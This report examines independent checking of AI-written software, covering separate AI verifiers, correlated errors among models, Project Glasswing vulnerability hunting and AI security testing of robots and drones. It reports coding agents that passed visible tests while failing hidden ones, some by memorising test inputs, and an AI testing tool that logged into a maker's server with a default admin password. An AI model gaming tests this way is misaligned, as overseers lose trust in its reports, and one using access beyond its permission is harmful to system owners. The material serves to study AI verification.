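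The EU AI Act does not normally classify an agent that books hotels as high-risk. If the agent runs on one of the most powerful models, the model's developer must test for systemic risks, but these are large-scale harms to the public, and the theft of one traveller's passport scan would not count. The Act therefore does not require anyone outside the company to try to hijack the agent before people give it access to their email.

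## When AI writes the code and the tests

A developer gives an AI coding agent a specification, and the agent writes the program, writes tests for it, fixes whatever fails and reports that the program is ready. The system that built the program therefore also tests it and judges whether it is ready.

Suppose the maker of the delivery drone asks an agent for software that keeps the drone within 120 metres of the ground. The tests the agent writes all pass, but they could still mislead the maker in several ways.

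An AI agent that writes both the program and the tests may misread a requirement and repeat the mistake in both. If a drone must stay within 120 metres of the ground, but the agent measures height from the take-off point, the tests will not reveal the error. A drone that takes off from a hilltop could fly 200 metres above the ground when it crosses a valley 80 metres deep.

The agent keeps changing the program until the tests pass, so it may also have worked toward the tests instead of the requirement. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April cite a study in which leading coding agents passed the tests they could see but failed hidden ones. Some of the programs had memorised the test inputs.

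Even if the program is correct, the tests cover only the cases the agent identified. If those don't include flying over a cliff, a later change could break that case and the tests would still pass.

### A separate verifier

Sion and April compared a coding agent's own tests with those of a separate AI verifier. The verifier worked in a fresh context, without the coding agent's conversation, reasoning or tests.

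In the first of two phases, it wrote tests from the specification without seeing the code, and it could not change those tests later. In the second, it read the code and added tests. It also received up to six mutants (copies of the program, each with a small deliberate error) that its tests had not yet caught, and it could write tests to catch them.

The verifier was not allowed to repair anything. It sent the builder a counterexample containing the input, what the program did and the requirement this violated. It left out the test code because the builder could have aimed at passing the tests, and it suggested no fixes because it would then have been verifying its own work.

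The experiment used three small Python services, each with ten requirements. Sion and April wrote one, and AI models from two other companies wrote the rest. The services had 46 seeded faults in total. Each fault was a small change that made a correct program fail a hidden set of tests while still passing the tests the builder could see. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the builder and the main verifier, and GPT-5.5 was the verifier from another provider. The researchers ran each service five times.

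| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model, before seeing the code | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Same model, after seeing the code | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Same model, both phases | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Other provider, both phases | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

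The same-model verifier, using both phases, caught 11 faults more often than the builder's tests did and one fault less often. The other 34 were ties. If the two were equally good, each of the 12 faults would be equally likely to favour either, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would be

2 × (12 + 1) ÷ 2¹² ≈ 0.006

The figure stays at 0.006 after the Holm correction for testing two hypotheses. The calculation treats the 12 faults as unrelated, but they came from only two services, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the figure indicates.

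The builder's tests missed a seeded fault in how the service handles repeated payment requests. If a customer's connection drops during a payment, the app may resend the request with the same key, so that the service recognises the repeat and does not charge twice. The specification tied the key to the user, and the builder programmed this correctly but never tested it. The seeded fault tied the key to the login session instead, so a customer who logged in again and retried would pay twice. Across this fault and a similar one, the builder's tests caught none in ten chances, and the verifier caught six in ten.

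Some of the verifier's advantage may have come from extra computation. It used about 126,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per run in addition to the builder's work, and the builder didn't get as many extra tokens to write more tests. A similar doubt applies to NASA's experiment at Langley.

Sion and April conclude that the verifier detects most faults before it sees the code. Their table makes this doubtful, because a verifier that saw the code from the start caught slightly more faults. Starting without the code had a clearer advantage in finding gaps in the specification. The researchers had deliberately left some points open, such as whether an empty payment key is valid. The same-model verifier that started without the code raised that question in most runs, while the builder and the verifier that started with the code never did.

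Tests written by the verifier from another provider did no better on average than the builder's own. This does not show that using a different model is useless, because the study compared only one pair, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at the task. It also used little more than half as many tokens. Still, by the original scoring, every set of tests missed one fault in the loans service in every run, whichever company's model wrote them.

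#### Correct programs that failed the check

Every program the builder wrote passed the hidden tests, so the experiment measured how well tests catch planted faults, not how often a verifier would stop a program with faults the agent introduced itself. The services were also much smaller than most commercial software.

The researchers' test equipment also had a fault. It ran every test without the inputs that some tests needed, so those tests failed even on correct programs. The fault accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the researchers counted as invalid. They excluded invalid tests from the detection rates, so the fault probably made the verifiers look slightly worse than they were.

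The improperly run tests had a larger effect on release decisions. With the two-phase verifier's raw results, a rule that blocked any program with a failed test would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. After the researchers ran the affected tests properly, the number fell to eight. In one case, the builder had identified the problem itself and refused to change its code.

Eight is still a lot, given that only 0.7 per cent of this verifier's tests were truly wrong, but a single wrong test is enough to block a program. In a set of 100 tests, each with a 0.7 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50 per cent. Someone therefore has to examine the failures before rejecting a program, which uses up some of the time the agents saved.

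### When separate programmers make the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), studied a method in which engineers run several separately written versions of a program and choose the output by vote. An Airbus airliner and the railway signals around Gothenburg already used pairs of programs similarly, and the signals turned red if the two programs' outputs differed.

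Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

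Programmers from different universities made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. The programmer with the most experience in real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as the others.

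The experiment covered one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of describing it inaccurately.

Ghanem's covariance formula also applies to two checkers. Suppose each misses 10 per cent of flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, so ten flaws in every thousand escape. If they miss exactly the same flaws, a hundred escape and the second checker has added nothing. For cases in between, with a correlation *r* between their misses,

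P(both miss) = 0.1 × 0.1 + *r* × 0.1 × 0.9

A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5 per cent, more than five times the figure for independent checkers.

### Correlated errors in AI models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. The experiment used 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests, 27 never failed in the million trials. The others failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometric. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

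Voting still helped, as groups of three programs failed on average 131 times in a million, compared with 387 for a single program. However, one program failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged only about 173. Much of the improvement therefore came from outvoting that program.

Using different models to write programs makes the programs' failures somewhat less alike. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs from different models achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24 per cent when one model wrote all five.

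Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of about 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If two AI checkers' misses were that closely correlated, the formula above would give a joint miss rate of about 8 per cent instead of 1 per cent. However, forecasting is a different task from finding flaws, and the models in that study were fairly old.

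### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

AI models can also look for vulnerabilities in software that people wrote. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, in which it and companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft would use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to secure critical software. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

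Finding a vulnerability and writing a working exploit for it are different skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps.

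The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations reported 262 per cent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, a minor one, and raised four false alarms.

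Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in this work may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. By May, Anthropic had counted 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 that the model had rated serious and found 90.6 per cent were real. About three in ten of those real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated.

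Fixing the flaws has been much slower. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 reported findings by November, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. It also notes that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells information about vulnerabilities. Some repairs may also be missing from the public list. Even so, the gap between reported findings and recorded fixes is very large. Schneier complains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic has withheld the details outsiders would need to check its claims.

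### AI testers on robots, drones and cars

In March 2026 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used an AI tool called CAI to attack a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. They report finding 38 vulnerabilities in about seven hours, and estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours. People guided the tool and sometimes stopped it. On the exoskeleton, a separate human-led team got similar results in about five hours. Alias Robotics develops CAI and employs most of the researchers.

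Many of the flaws were basic. Anyone on the lawnmower's local network could take full control of it, and it contained a password that worked for the maker's whole fleet. The tool then logged in to the maker's server with a default administrator password and listed 267 connected robots. Buying a robot doesn't give permission to access its maker's server, but a fast automated tool can do so before anyone intervenes. The exoskeleton's maker replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports".

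*Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to search the drone autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot for logic errors, which ordinary fuzzers tend to miss. One agent proposed possible flaws, another wrote tests and ran them in a simulator, and a third checked the flight records. The first agent proposed 428 flaws, but 235 needed hardware that the simulator could not imitate. The system reported 147 of the rest as likely flaws. Human experts rejected 40 and removed two duplicates, leaving 105 previously unknown flaws.

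In one case, a drone running PX4 switches to "hold" when the operator orders a pause, but keeps flying toward its next destination. In another, the operator can move the drone's home point into a no-fly zone, and "return home" then takes the drone there. These are mainly safety problems if only the operator can send commands. On a drone without message signing, a stranger within radio range could trigger them too.

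The researchers also gave four models the complete source files for one part of PX4 and asked them to find a known flaw. All four missed it and reported more familiar kinds of error. When the researchers supplied only the relevant pieces of code, the strongest model found the flaw in all three attempts. The models apparently shared a tendency to look for the errors they had seen most often in training, and people overcame it by preparing the input better.

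In *CyberLLM*, Petrovic, Jeddou and Ben Fraj (2026) planted 47 vulnerabilities in nine pieces of vehicle software. A tool with fixed rules found 34 per cent of them. Adding a language model raised this to about 70 per cent, which still left roughly 14 undetected.

### Does cheap testing make independence easier?

Cheap AI testing makes some kinds of independent testing easier to afford. An approval authority could use AI to search every software update a carmaker issues for vulnerabilities, which would be impractical with human red teams. A city that buys drones could test them itself instead of relying on a report the maker paid for. Researchers could examine less popular robots that few people have time to study.

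Technical independence may become harder. If the maker, the security firm it hires and the government's testers all use the same model with similar instructions, their checks may look separate but miss the same flaws. All three would also depend on the company that supplies the model. According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Anthropic now sorts users of its security models into three levels of access, so an AI developer can influence who can test with the best tools.

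Correlated errors do less damage in a search for vulnerabilities than in a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. Their majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, yet at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. Some of those right answers must have been lucky guesses, and a voter cannot tell which of the models' answers are right. A security tester often can, because a working exploit shows that a flaw is real even if only one of 15 models found it. Trying several models is therefore worthwhile if someone checks what each one reports.

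Testers can also use methods that do not depend on a model's judgment. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software written by an AI agent that does not decide whether its work is correct. A proof tool checks the code against its specification, other tests compare its results with published answers, and the finished program has to communicate with software that other people wrote. Code that matches a wrong specification would still pass the proof check, as the builders of DARPA's quadcopter learned from its geofence, but testing it with other people's software might expose the mistake.

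Buyers can measure how much a second tester adds by planting flaws and comparing which ones each tester misses. If two testers each miss ten of 100 planted flaws, and eight of those flaws are the same, adding the second tester reduces the share missed only from 10 to 8 per cent. The buyer would then probably do better to pay for a different method than for a third tester of the same kind.
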